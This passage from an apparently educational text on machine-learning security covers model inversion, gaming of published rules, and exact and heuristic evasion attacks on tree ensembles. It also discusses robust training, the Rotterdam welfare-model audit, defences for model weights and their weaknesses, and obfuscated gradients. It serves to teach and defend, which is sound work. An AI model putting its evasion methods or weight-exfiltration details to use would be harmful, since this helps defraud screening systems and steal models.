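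Suppose an attacker knows that a neighbour is one of these borrowers and defaulted, and wants to know whether the neighbour had been in their job for less than five years. Of the 90 borrowers who defaulted, 80 had, so the probability is 89%. Inferring a fact about a person from a model in this way is called model inversion. The same reasoning applies to more private facts, such as medical history or sexual behaviour.

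In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested this on two trees that other people had published on BigML (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*). Both trees were trained on survey data. One survey asked Americans how they liked their steak and about risky behaviour, including whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other, the General Social Survey, a large study of American life, asked whether people had watched a pornographic film in the past year.

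The simulated attacker knew most of a participant's other answers and tried to infer the sensitive one. The white-box attacker had the tree and the counts for each path. The black-box attacker had only query access and the general statistics that BigML published about the data and the model's errors. Precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of actual "yes" answers that the attacker found.

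| Survey | Attacker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak survey (332 people) | White-box | 100% | 21.1% |
| Steak survey (332 people) | Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| General Social Survey (16,127 people) | White-box | 100% | 0.7% |
| General Social Survey (16,127 people) | Black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% |

The white-box attacker was always right when it guessed "yes", while more than half of the black-box attacker's "yes" guesses on the General Social Survey were wrong. But the white-box attacker's recall was low. It found about 12 of the 57 people who had answered "yes" in the steak survey and roughly 20 of 3,000 in the General Social Survey, so the tree revealed little about most participants.

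The attack mainly put at risk the people whose answers had helped to train the tree. When the researchers trained trees on half of the data, the attack was much less precise for people in the other half. Leaking a tree may therefore do more harm to the people who supplied the training data than to the model owner's current customers.

An owner can reduce this risk by deleting the counts from the file, since a tree needs only the values at its leaves to make a prediction. Controlling where the tree tests the sensitive feature may also help. Fredrikson and colleagues found that for the steak survey, testing that feature first gave the most accurate tree and left the attacker only about 1% more accurate than someone who always guessed the most common answer.

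Some attacks need less information. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes a model inversion attack, tested on decision trees and neural networks, that uses only the predicted labels, so adding noise to the confidence values doesn't stop it. The study also found that some groups in the training data were more exposed than others.

### Rules published on purpose

Banks and public bodies often explain their rules deliberately, so that people know what to aim for and can appeal against mistakes. If anyone may read the rules, it isn't obvious why reading a leaked tree should count as an attack. The answer depends partly on what the reader does next. The applicant with an income of 29.2 could reach 30 in at least three ways:

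- Forge a payslip. The input is false, and this is fraud whether the rule is public or secret.
- Ask the employer to pay an €800 bonus a month early, so that it counts towards this year. The input is true, but the applicant is no better able to repay the loan.
- Work more hours and earn another €800 a year. The input is true, and the applicant really is better able to repay.

The tree gives the same answer in all three cases, because it receives only the number 30.

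Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use the word "gaming" in *Strategic Classification* for behaviour like moving the bonus, which breaks no rule but gives an unintended advantage. In their example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because this number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

A survey by Podimata (2025), *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, explains the difference in terms of cause. Changing a causal feature changes the outcome being predicted, while changing a proxy feature changes only the prediction. For example, studying more makes someone a better student, but buying books to store in the attic doesn't. A borrower who pays off debts probably becomes less likely to default, but one who stays in an unwanted job to reach five years may not.

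Research on strategic classification models a game in which the decision-maker first publishes a rule. Each applicant then makes the easiest change that leads to approval, provided approval is worth the effort. The decision-maker can account for these changes when choosing the rule.

Suppose the loan is worth €500 to an applicant, and raising the income on the form by €1,000 through tricks such as moving a bonus costs €400. An applicant can afford to add up to 500/400 = 1.25 thousand euros to their income. With a published threshold of 30, everyone whose ordinary income is above 28.75 can get the loan. If the bank announces 31.25 instead, only people above 30 will find the tricks worthwhile. An applicant with 29.2 would have to add 2.05, which costs €820, more than the loan is worth to them.

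Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here, but that doing so is computationally hard for costs in general. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, their method did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

The higher threshold hurts honest applicants. Someone with an income of 30.5 now has to use the same tricks to get a loan the bank wants to give them, and is turned down if they refuse. The bank also has to know roughly what gaming costs applicants.

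Encouraging real improvement is harder than discouraging gaming because gaming is usually easier than improving. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) gives conditions under which a rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it. When gaming is easier, a single decision can't motivate improvement without outside help, such as a subsidy, according to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026). *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds in its model that people close to the threshold choose easy manipulation that may fail over harder improvement that is certain to work. The applicant with 29.2 is in much this position.

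Repeated decisions may help. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* models people who move up or down a series of levels over time. A well-designed series can lead them to reach a high level by honest means alone, even though cheating takes less effort at every step. A bank could do something similar by starting with small loans and raising the limit after each repayment.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) trains classifiers that account for both gaming and improvement. On all five datasets, a larger share of the people who responded to the rule really improved under these classifiers than under a standard one. If the decision-maker can't learn which changes are real improvements, the paper recommends treating them all as gaming.

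The traditional alternative is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider this robust, because rules can leak and outsiders can learn about them from past decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the rule can hurt the decision-maker, who gets a weaker guarantee on the number of mistakes in the paper's model. These theoretical results depend on how the models describe people's behaviour. Podimata notes that most such models assume applicants know the whole rule, which is rarely true in practice.

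The case for publishing also depends on the tree's purpose. Many loan applicants can meet the bank's conditions honestly. In the fraud-screening tree from earlier, someone with a stolen card can avoid a block by keeping each payment to €900 or less and making no more than four attempts an hour, but those payments are still fraudulent. Honest customers don't need to know these limits.

A bank might explain that its decisions consider income, debts and time in the job without publishing the exact thresholds. A leak of the tree would give those thresholds to a few people, who could adjust their applications while everyone else had to guess. If the bank published the thresholds, every applicant would at least have the same information.

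## Attacks on forests and boosted trees

An attacker can check every leaf of a single decision tree and pick the one that requires the least change to the input. Many systems that screen for malware, phishing or online fraud instead use a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees. An attacker with the model file can still read each tree, but no single tree determines the output, so reading them one at a time reveals little about what the whole model will predict.

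Random forests and boosted trees are the most common ensembles. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random part of the data and averages the trees' outputs. A boosted model trains its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

### How the boxes overlap

Suppose the bank replaces its loan tree with three trees that each test one feature. It adds up the trees' values and approves the loan if the total is above zero.

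| Test | Value if yes | Value if no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the income at least 30? | +2 | −2 |
| Is the debt ratio at most 0.40? | +1 | −2 |
| Is the income at least 45? | +2 | −1 |

Each tree divides the possible applicants into two boxes. An applicant falls into one box of every tree, and the region where those three boxes overlap is also a box. Three trees with two leaves each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but two of these are impossible, because no income is both below 30 and at least 45. The other six give these totals:

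| | Debt ratio at most 0.40 | Debt ratio above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 30 | −2, refuse | −5, refuse |
| Income from 30 to just under 45 | +2, approve | −1, refuse |
| Income of 45 or more | +5, approve | +2, approve |

The debt ratio affects the decision only for incomes between 30 and 45. None of the three trees contains this rule, which appears only when someone adds up their outputs.

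With three trees, anyone can do this by hand, but K trees with N leaves each have up to N^K combinations. For 500 trees with only two leaves each, that is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible, but a real ensemble usually still has far too many to list.

### Why gradients don't help directly

As in a single tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. More trees make the boxes smaller, but the total is still constant inside each one. An applicant with an income of 38 and a debt ratio of 0.50 has a total of −1, and the gradient doesn't indicate that an income of 45 would be enough. The gradient steps that worked on DeepSpeech would therefore never move the input from its starting point.

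Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, get round this by replacing each yes-or-no test with a logistic curve. For the test "is the income x at least 45?", the smoothed answer is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 45)/(τσ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of incomes and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the curve is. If σ is 10 and τ is 0.5, an income of 38 gives q ≈ 0.20. The third tree's value becomes 2 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.80 ≈ −0.4, and it rises by about 0.1 for every extra €1,000. The attacker now has a slope to follow.

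With τ = 0.05, q is below one in a million and the slope almost disappears. A high temperature gives a useful gradient but a less faithful copy of the model, so the attacker needs to check the result on the original trees. Castiglione and colleagues also add random noise to one feature at a time, which helps the search escape flat areas. The method requires the thresholds and leaf values, so it suits an attacker with a leaked model.

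### Finding the smallest change exactly

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) shows how to compute the smallest change to an input that alters an ensemble's output. It expresses the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Standard software can solve such programs.

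For the three small trees, let a = 1 if the income is at least 30, b = 1 if the debt ratio is at most 0.40, and c = 1 if the income is at least 45. Otherwise each variable is 0. The program needs one consistency constraint,

c ≤ a

because an income of at least 45 is also at least 30. The total of the three trees is 4a + 3b + 3c − 5, so to get the loan the attacker needs

4a + 3b + 3c − 5 > 0

The objective measures the change to the input. For the applicant with 38 and 0.50, reaching an income of 45 takes 7% of the feature's range (0 to 100), and reaching a debt ratio of 0.40 takes 10% of its range (0 to 1). Falling below an income of 30 would take about 8%. The program therefore minimises

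8(1 − a) + 10b + 7c

The best solution is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, at a cost of 7. In this solution, the applicant raises the income to 45 and leaves the debts unchanged.

Trees with several tests also need a variable for each leaf. Take the four-leaf loan tree from before, and let l₁ to l₄ stand for its leaves in the order of its rules. The constraints include

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = a

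l₁ ≤ b ≤ 1 − l₂

The first constraint makes the applicant reach exactly one leaf. The second restricts applicants with incomes of at least 30 to the first two leaves. The third requires a low debt ratio for the first leaf and a high one for the second, and has no effect if the applicant reaches neither. A similar constraint covers years in the job. If another tree also tests whether the income is at least 30, it uses the same variable a, so the solver can't give the two trees contradictory incomes.

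The attacker can choose how to measure the change. Kantchelian and colleagues used four measures: the number of features changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one feature. Extra constraints can rule out impossible inputs, such as an applicant who is both married and divorced.

They also proved that finding any input with a chosen output, however large the change, is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an ensemble. Solving 3-SAT means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is true. Each clause becomes one tree, with a single bad leaf for inputs that make the clause false. With 13 clauses, each bad leaf is worth −13 and every other leaf +1. One false clause makes the total at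 most −13 + 12 = −1, so an input scores above zero only if it makes all 13 clauses true.

This applies to the hardest cases and gives the owner of an ordinary model little protection. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 pixels. Their ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of test images, and their forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20%. The researchers then computed the smallest change that would fool each model on each of 100 images. Both ensembles were among the most accurate models, but they were easier to fool than the other five on all four measures of the change's size.

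The comparison slightly favours two of the other models, a neural network and a support vector machine, because the researchers attacked them with approximate methods that may have missed smaller changes. But the tree ensembles were also more fragile than the three remaining models, two of them linear classifiers, for which the researchers computed exact results. Their fragility complicates the idea that adversarial examples exist because networks are nearly linear, since tree ensembles are highly non-linear.

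### A faster search over leaf combinations

The exact method can take minutes or even an hour per input on a large ensemble. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a faster attack that doesn't guarantee the smallest change. It starts from an input that already has the desired output, lists the leaf that input reaches in every tree, and then changes one leaf at a time.

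For the applicant with 38 and 0.50, the search could start from someone the bank approves, with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.30. This person gets a "yes" from all three trees:

1. The closest point to the applicant with three "yes" answers has an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 0.40, at a cost of 7 + 10 = 17.
2. Changing the first tree's answer is impossible while the third stays at "yes". Changing the second tree's answer still gives approval and reduces the cost to 7. Changing the third tree's answer also gives approval, at a cost of 10. The search picks the cheapest.
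3. From there, no single change gives approval at a lower cost, so the search stops at an income of 45.

Here the search finds the same answer as the integer program, but in larger ensembles it can stop too early, so Zhang and colleagues run it from 20 random starting points. The search is fast because it examines only the trees whose thresholds keep the current point from moving closer to the original. On a handwritten-digit model, the search finished in about 159 steps. Each step examined about 368 neighbouring combinations, which took roughly as much computation as running the model once.

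They compared it with three attacks that need only the model's outputs. SignOPT and HSJA follow the boundary between two labels, much as the Boundary Attack does. In a tree ensemble this boundary looks like a staircase, and these attacks can get stuck in a corner where every small move either loses the desired output or increases the perturbation. Cube, designed for trees, changes a few features at random and keeps the changes that help.

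The table gives the average perturbation and time per input for ordinary boosted trees. The perturbation is the largest change to any feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Exact method | Leaf search | Cube | HSJA | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.056 (0.08 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) | 0.080 (0.24 s) | 0.078 (0.07 s) | 0.083 (0.34 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) | 0.013 (15 min) | 0.028 (0.37 s) | 0.038 (5.5 s) | 0.065 (1.8 s) | 0.155 (4.4 s) |
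| Covtype (forest types) | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.036 (0.96 s) | 0.074 (0.21 s) | 0.047 (0.51 s) |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.005 (0.86 s) | 0.012 (0.16 s) | 0.009 (0.47 s) |

On the HIGGS model, the leaf search was about 87,000 times faster than the exact method and found changes of similar size. On the Fashion-MNIST model, its changes were about twice as large as necessary. The difference hardly matters to most attackers, but an owner who used the leaf search to measure that model's robustness would overestimate it by about a factor of two.

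Cube's perturbations are only moderately larger than those of the leaf search, so an attacker without the parameters can also find fairly small perturbations if they can make unlimited queries. But the times in the table come from attacks on a local copy. Cube, HSJA and SignOPT each need at least 100 queries per step, which would be slow and easy to notice on a real service.

### Training trees to resist a white-box attacker

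An owner can train an ensemble on the assumption that attackers will know everything about it. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their boosted trees this way. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in every training image to mislead the existing model, then added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images.

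The resulting model was slightly more accurate than the original, with an error rate of 0.20%, and attackers had to change many more pixels to fool it. But it became more fragile by the other three measures. Training against changes to a few pixels made it more sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels.

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead accounts for the attacker when choosing each test. Ordinary training picks the test that best separates the training examples, whereas TREANT picks the one that best separates them after an attacker has made the most harmful changes allowed. It also restricts tests lower in the tree so that they don't give the attacker a better option than the one already accounted for.

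The attacker has a budget and a list of possible changes, each of which uses up part of the budget. On a dataset about credit-card defaults, for example, the attacker could shorten a payment delay by a month, reduce a bill or raise the credit limit, using 10 units of the budget per change. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

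| Budget in training and attack | Adversarial boosting (Kantchelian and colleagues) | Robust trees (another earlier method) | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| 30 | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.745 |
| 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Treant's performance barely fell as the attacker's budget grew. Ordinary forests and boosted trees did far worse, and on a wine quality dataset, half the largest budget made their predictions almost random. Calzavara and colleagues describe Treant's loss of performance without an attack as slight.

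*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how hard it is for spammers to raise or lower each of 25 features of spam links on Twitter. Adding hops to a chain of redirects costs them almost nothing, but spreading their landing pages over more servers means renting machines from hosts that tolerate crime. During training, the paper's method considers which examples an attacker could feasibly push across each possible threshold, given these estimates, and assigns them to whichever side makes the threshold look worse.

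The researchers then attacked the models with the integer program, which finds the smallest change to an input that evades a model when the attacker has all the parameters. The table shows two of their 19 models.

| Model | Cost of evading it | Accuracy | Harmless links marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 1× | 99.38% | 0.89% |
| Most robust cost-aware model | 10.6× | 96.54% | 4.09% |
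| Cost-aware model with a smaller assumed budget | 9.9× | 98.24% | 2.05% |

Of the roughly 71,000 harmless links in the test set, the most robust model would wrongly block about 2,900, and the ordinary model about 630. The model in the last row gives almost the same protection as the most robust one with half as many false alarms, so an owner would probably prefer it. Assuming a stronger attacker during training doesn't always help, since several models that allowed for larger changes were both less accurate and easier to evade.

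The simulated attacker already had the file, so these gains don't require secrecy, but they do rely on the estimates of what each change costs. If a spammer finds a cheap way to make a change the owner considered expensive, the model may be easier to evade than the tests suggest.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

People can also use a copy of an ensemble to check whether it is fair. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used boosted trees to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. It combined 500 trees, each with up to nine tests, into a score from 0 to 1. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

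Lighthouse and its partners got the files in stages. Rotterdam first released the model's training code, a list of the variables and their importance, evaluations, and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the audit at that point as partial. In autumn 2022 the city agreed to hand over the trained model. It did so when it faced possible court action, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

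The city released all of this deliberately, so it was not a parameter leak, but it exposed the training data by accident. It had refused to release that data because of privacy concerns and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. The page's source code contained the real records behind the charts, which covered 12,707 people and did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. They moved it to secure storage, used it for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

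The model file let Lighthouse and Wired magazine score invented people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which republishes their article, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranks 16,815th. A higher number means more suspicion, and anyone above about 27,000 risks an investigation. The journalists then change him step by step into "Sara", a struggling single mother.

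| Change | New rank |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 28,717 |

They also turned the same man into "Yusef", a migrant who speaks Arabic but not Dutch, shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job. He ended up at 28,746. The size of each step depends on the rest of the profile, just as the debt ratio mattered to the bank only at some incomes. Men and women can take different branches with different tests, so it is hard to tell from the trees alone how much gender matters.

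To measure the effect across many people, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to count as high-risk. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to count as high-risk as people with good Dutch. People given a combination of traits describing a migrant mother were more than five times as likely to be flagged as people given the opposite traits.

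The files also exposed obvious mistakes. The model recorded any caseworker comment in certain fields as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Being young raised the score more than any other trait, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The journalists repeated their tests on synthetic people and got mostly similar results. Much of the audit might therefore have been possible without the accidental release, although the journalists designed the synthetic data to resemble the real records. Even with the model and the data, they couldn't tell whether the groups with high scores really broke the rules more often, because the city wouldn't say which people in the data had done so. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings about bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

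Such access is rare. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that US agencies regularly cite trade secrets to refuse requests. He also writes that Rotterdam used its algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but according to Lighthouse, the algorithm only selected people for investigation, and some of them then lost benefits.

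Other authorities have argued that disclosure would make fraud easier. A welfare recipient with the file could in principle use the leaf search to find the smallest change that lowers their score, but many of the inputs would be hard to fake because they are facts such as age or come from the city's own records and caseworkers. Rotterdam had also stopped using the model before it released the file, so nobody could use the file to avoid an investigation.

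Outside audits matter most where the owner hasn't audited the model. Rotterdam's code included a bias test that the city never ran, though it ran similar ones. France's social security agency has never audited its own model for bias, as it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

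## Defences before and after a leak

An owner can defend a model by keeping its parameters secret, or by making the model hard to fool even for someone who has them. Secrecy doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but one leak can permanently end the secrecy, so an owner who relies on it also needs a plan for responding to a leak.

### Keeping the parameters secret

Access control determines which people and programs can read the model file. It prevents the simplest kind of theft, in which an outsider or a curious employee copies the file. It fails when someone with permission passes the file on, as probably happened with LLaMA, or when an intruder uses stolen credentials, as at Fireworks. Most employees who work with a model need to run it but don't need to read its weights, so the American research organisation RAND (2024) recommends software that lets authorised staff use the weights without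 easily copying them. Access control offers little protection on a phone or laptop that the attacker owns, because the attacker controls the operating system that enforces it.

Encryption at rest scrambles the stored model file with a key that the owner keeps elsewhere, so a thief who takes a disk or a backup gets nothing usable. The protection ends when a program decrypts the model to run it, and researchers have extracted models from many phone apps at that point.

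Owners can cover that gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps its memory encrypted and closed to all other software, including the operating system. RAND uses the term confidential computing. A typical setup works as follows:

1. The owner stores the encrypted model on the server.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the TEE and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip.
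3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
4. If both are right, the key server sends the decryption key, and the program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

This protects the weights from a dishonest administrator, or from an intruder who has taken over the rest of the server. It doesn't help if the approved program itself has a function that sends out the weights, as SGLang does.

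OWASP considers TEEs highly effective and says they help against side-channel attacks such as DeepSniffer. That is probably too optimistic for a TEE that only encrypts its data, because DeepSniffer works on encrypted data too. OWASP also suggests shielding the hardware and adding random delays or noise. Noise mostly slows an attacker down, because averaging n recordings reduces it by a factor of √n. If the owner doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many recordings.

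A TEE is also weaker in a device that the attacker owns and can open. In 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors, including the kind of Intel signing key used in step 2. An attacker with that key can forge the signature and get the model owner's server to send the decryption key to an unapproved program.

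Model obfuscation, such as the scrambled names in many phone apps, mostly just slows an attacker down. The model still has to give the right output, so an attacker can watch the program run and work out what each part does. If the payment company renamed the features in its fraud-screening tree f1, f2 and f3, the attacker could raise the amount of a test payment and see which comparison's result changes.

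Limits on outgoing data are useful even after an intruder has reached the weights. A large language model can take up terabytes, while its answers are short. Suppose a server sends text to 1,000 customers at once, at 50 tokens per second each. With about four bytes per token, that is 200 kilobytes per second. If the hardware blocks anything faster, an intruder who used the whole connection would need these times to copy a model:

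| Model | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 2 terabytes | 116 days |
| The same model, quantised to a quarter of its size | 500 gigabytes | 29 days |
| A model of miqu's size at full precision | 140 gigabytes | 8 days |
| Google's offline speech recogniser, uncompressed | 450 megabytes | 38 minutes |
| A decision tree | 20 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds |

Such a limit gives the owner of a very large model time to notice a theft, but does almost nothing to protect a speech recogniser or a decision tree. It has no effect on a model that the owner has already shipped to the attacker's device. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

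RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A thief can steal the weights from a single forgotten copy on a badly protected machine.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels according to which attackers each one should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

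| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, tracking of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
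| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but much less about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND said SL5 was not yet possible. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a formal standard.

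The report focuses on weights partly because they are easier to protect than the architecture. Many engineers need to know the architecture for their work, and it is small enough that one of them can leak it from memory. An owner should therefore plan for attackers who know the architecture, even if the weights are safe. In the DeepSniffer experiments, that knowledge alone made transferred attacks much more successful.

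### What the laboratories have in place

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed among its defences limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval, and control over the software on employees' computers. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and its systems reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid. This would make a theft like the one at Fireworks harder to repeat.

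According to the same report, the attackers that these measures are not designed to stop include states with new methods of attack, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which covers any employee with persistent access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 requires protection from insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal was lower than SL3 on this point.

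In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems containing weights. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

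The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a 2025 Financial Times report, describes similar steps at OpenAI. The company kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and let employees see only projects they were cleared for.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's own statements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that in August the company acknowledged that its security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. Anthropic added that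 no leading developer had reached the level required.

The Israeli news site Ynet reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Ynet also says the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

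### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, which soldiers can easily change, should have to stay secret. Applied to machine learning, the argument runs as follows:

1. An outsider may obtain the parameters of a deployed model.
2. The owner may not notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place.
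3. Hiding the parameters doesn't remove the model's weaknesses. The voice detector outputs "no voice" for the altered slice (0.55, 0.55) whether or not anyone knows its weights.
4. If a defence works only against people who don't know the parameters, it has made the weaknesses harder to find but hasn't removed them.

A defence that fails once the model leaks relied on secrecy and did not make the model itself robust. To measure robustness, an owner should test the model against an attacker who knows both the model and its defences.

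The first premise is the most debatable. A state may well want the weights of a leading language model, but perhaps nobody will ever try to steal a small firm's image classifier. The third premise is hard to dispute, since a model's output doesn't depend on who has a copy.

Weights make a poor key, which weakens the objection that they are the key Kerckhoffs allows to be secret. Carlini and his co-authors treated them as the key when they extracted small networks, but every answer the model gives reveals something about them, and replacing them can be expensive. Changing the key of a good cipher makes the old key useless, whereas new weights may be vulnerable to the same attacks as the old ones. In *Post-breach Recovery* (2022), Shan, Ding and colleagues made adversarial examples on leaked image classifiers and tried them on new versions trained from scratch. The attacks succeeded 97.2% of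 the time on the leaked versions and 86.6% on the new ones.

Another reply is that secrecy still makes an attack harder and delays it. The speech experiments support this, because attackers who had DeepSpeech's weights needed no queries and got much quieter perturbations. A delay may be enough for an owner who replaces the model often or watches for suspicious queries. But later attacks on commercial recognisers needed only about 35 queries, so the extra work can shrink quickly as methods improve. It can also disappear for many attackers at once if someone posts the model file online.

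The reply is therefore a good reason to keep parameters secret, but not to rely on secrecy alone. It is stronger for the fraud-screening tree, where a thief who knows the €900 limit can stay under it. Cost-aware tree training can help if the model can use features that criminals find hard to change.

### Obfuscated gradients

Some defences seemed to pass the white-box test because they made the gradient useless, without making the model harder to fool. Suppose the owner of the voice detector rounds both measurements to one decimal place before they reach the neuron. Tiny changes to the input then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method leaves the slice (0.6, 0.5) unchanged, so the detector looks robust.

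An attacker can get round this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, which gives (4, −6) as before. A step of 0.06 changes the slice to (0.54, 0.56), which the detector rounds to (0.5, 0.6). The score is

4·0.5 − 6·0.6 + 1 = −0.6

and the output is "no voice". Without rounding, the attacker needed steps of just over 0.04. With rounding they need just over 0.05, so the defence adds very little.

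In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

They used a different method for each cause:

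- If a step such as rounding destroys the gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when working backwards through the model, but keeps the real step when running it forwards.
- If the defence changes the input or the model at random, each gradient is different, so the attacker averages many of them. Yakura and Sakuma did much the same with room echoes.
- If a very long calculation makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that give a usable gradient.

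The paper also lists warning signs that a defence may only be hiding the gradient. For example, a black-box attack may work better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Attacks may keep failing even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, when an attacker could replace the input with a completely different one.

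Later defences also failed. Shan and colleagues cite one method that defeated four detection-based defences, and another study that broke 13 defences with a separate attack for each. Tree ensembles have useless gradients, yet they were the easiest models to fool in tests by Kantchelian and colleagues.

### Adversarial training

The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks against itself. Its goal is to find parameters θ that minimise

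average of max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ no larger than ε

where x is a training input, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the perturbation. In each round, the program uses the current weights to find a perturbation that increases the loss on each example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples.

Steps of 0.05 can lower the original voice detector's score by 0.5. Adversarial training might instead produce

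s = 4·x₁ − 2·x₂ − 1

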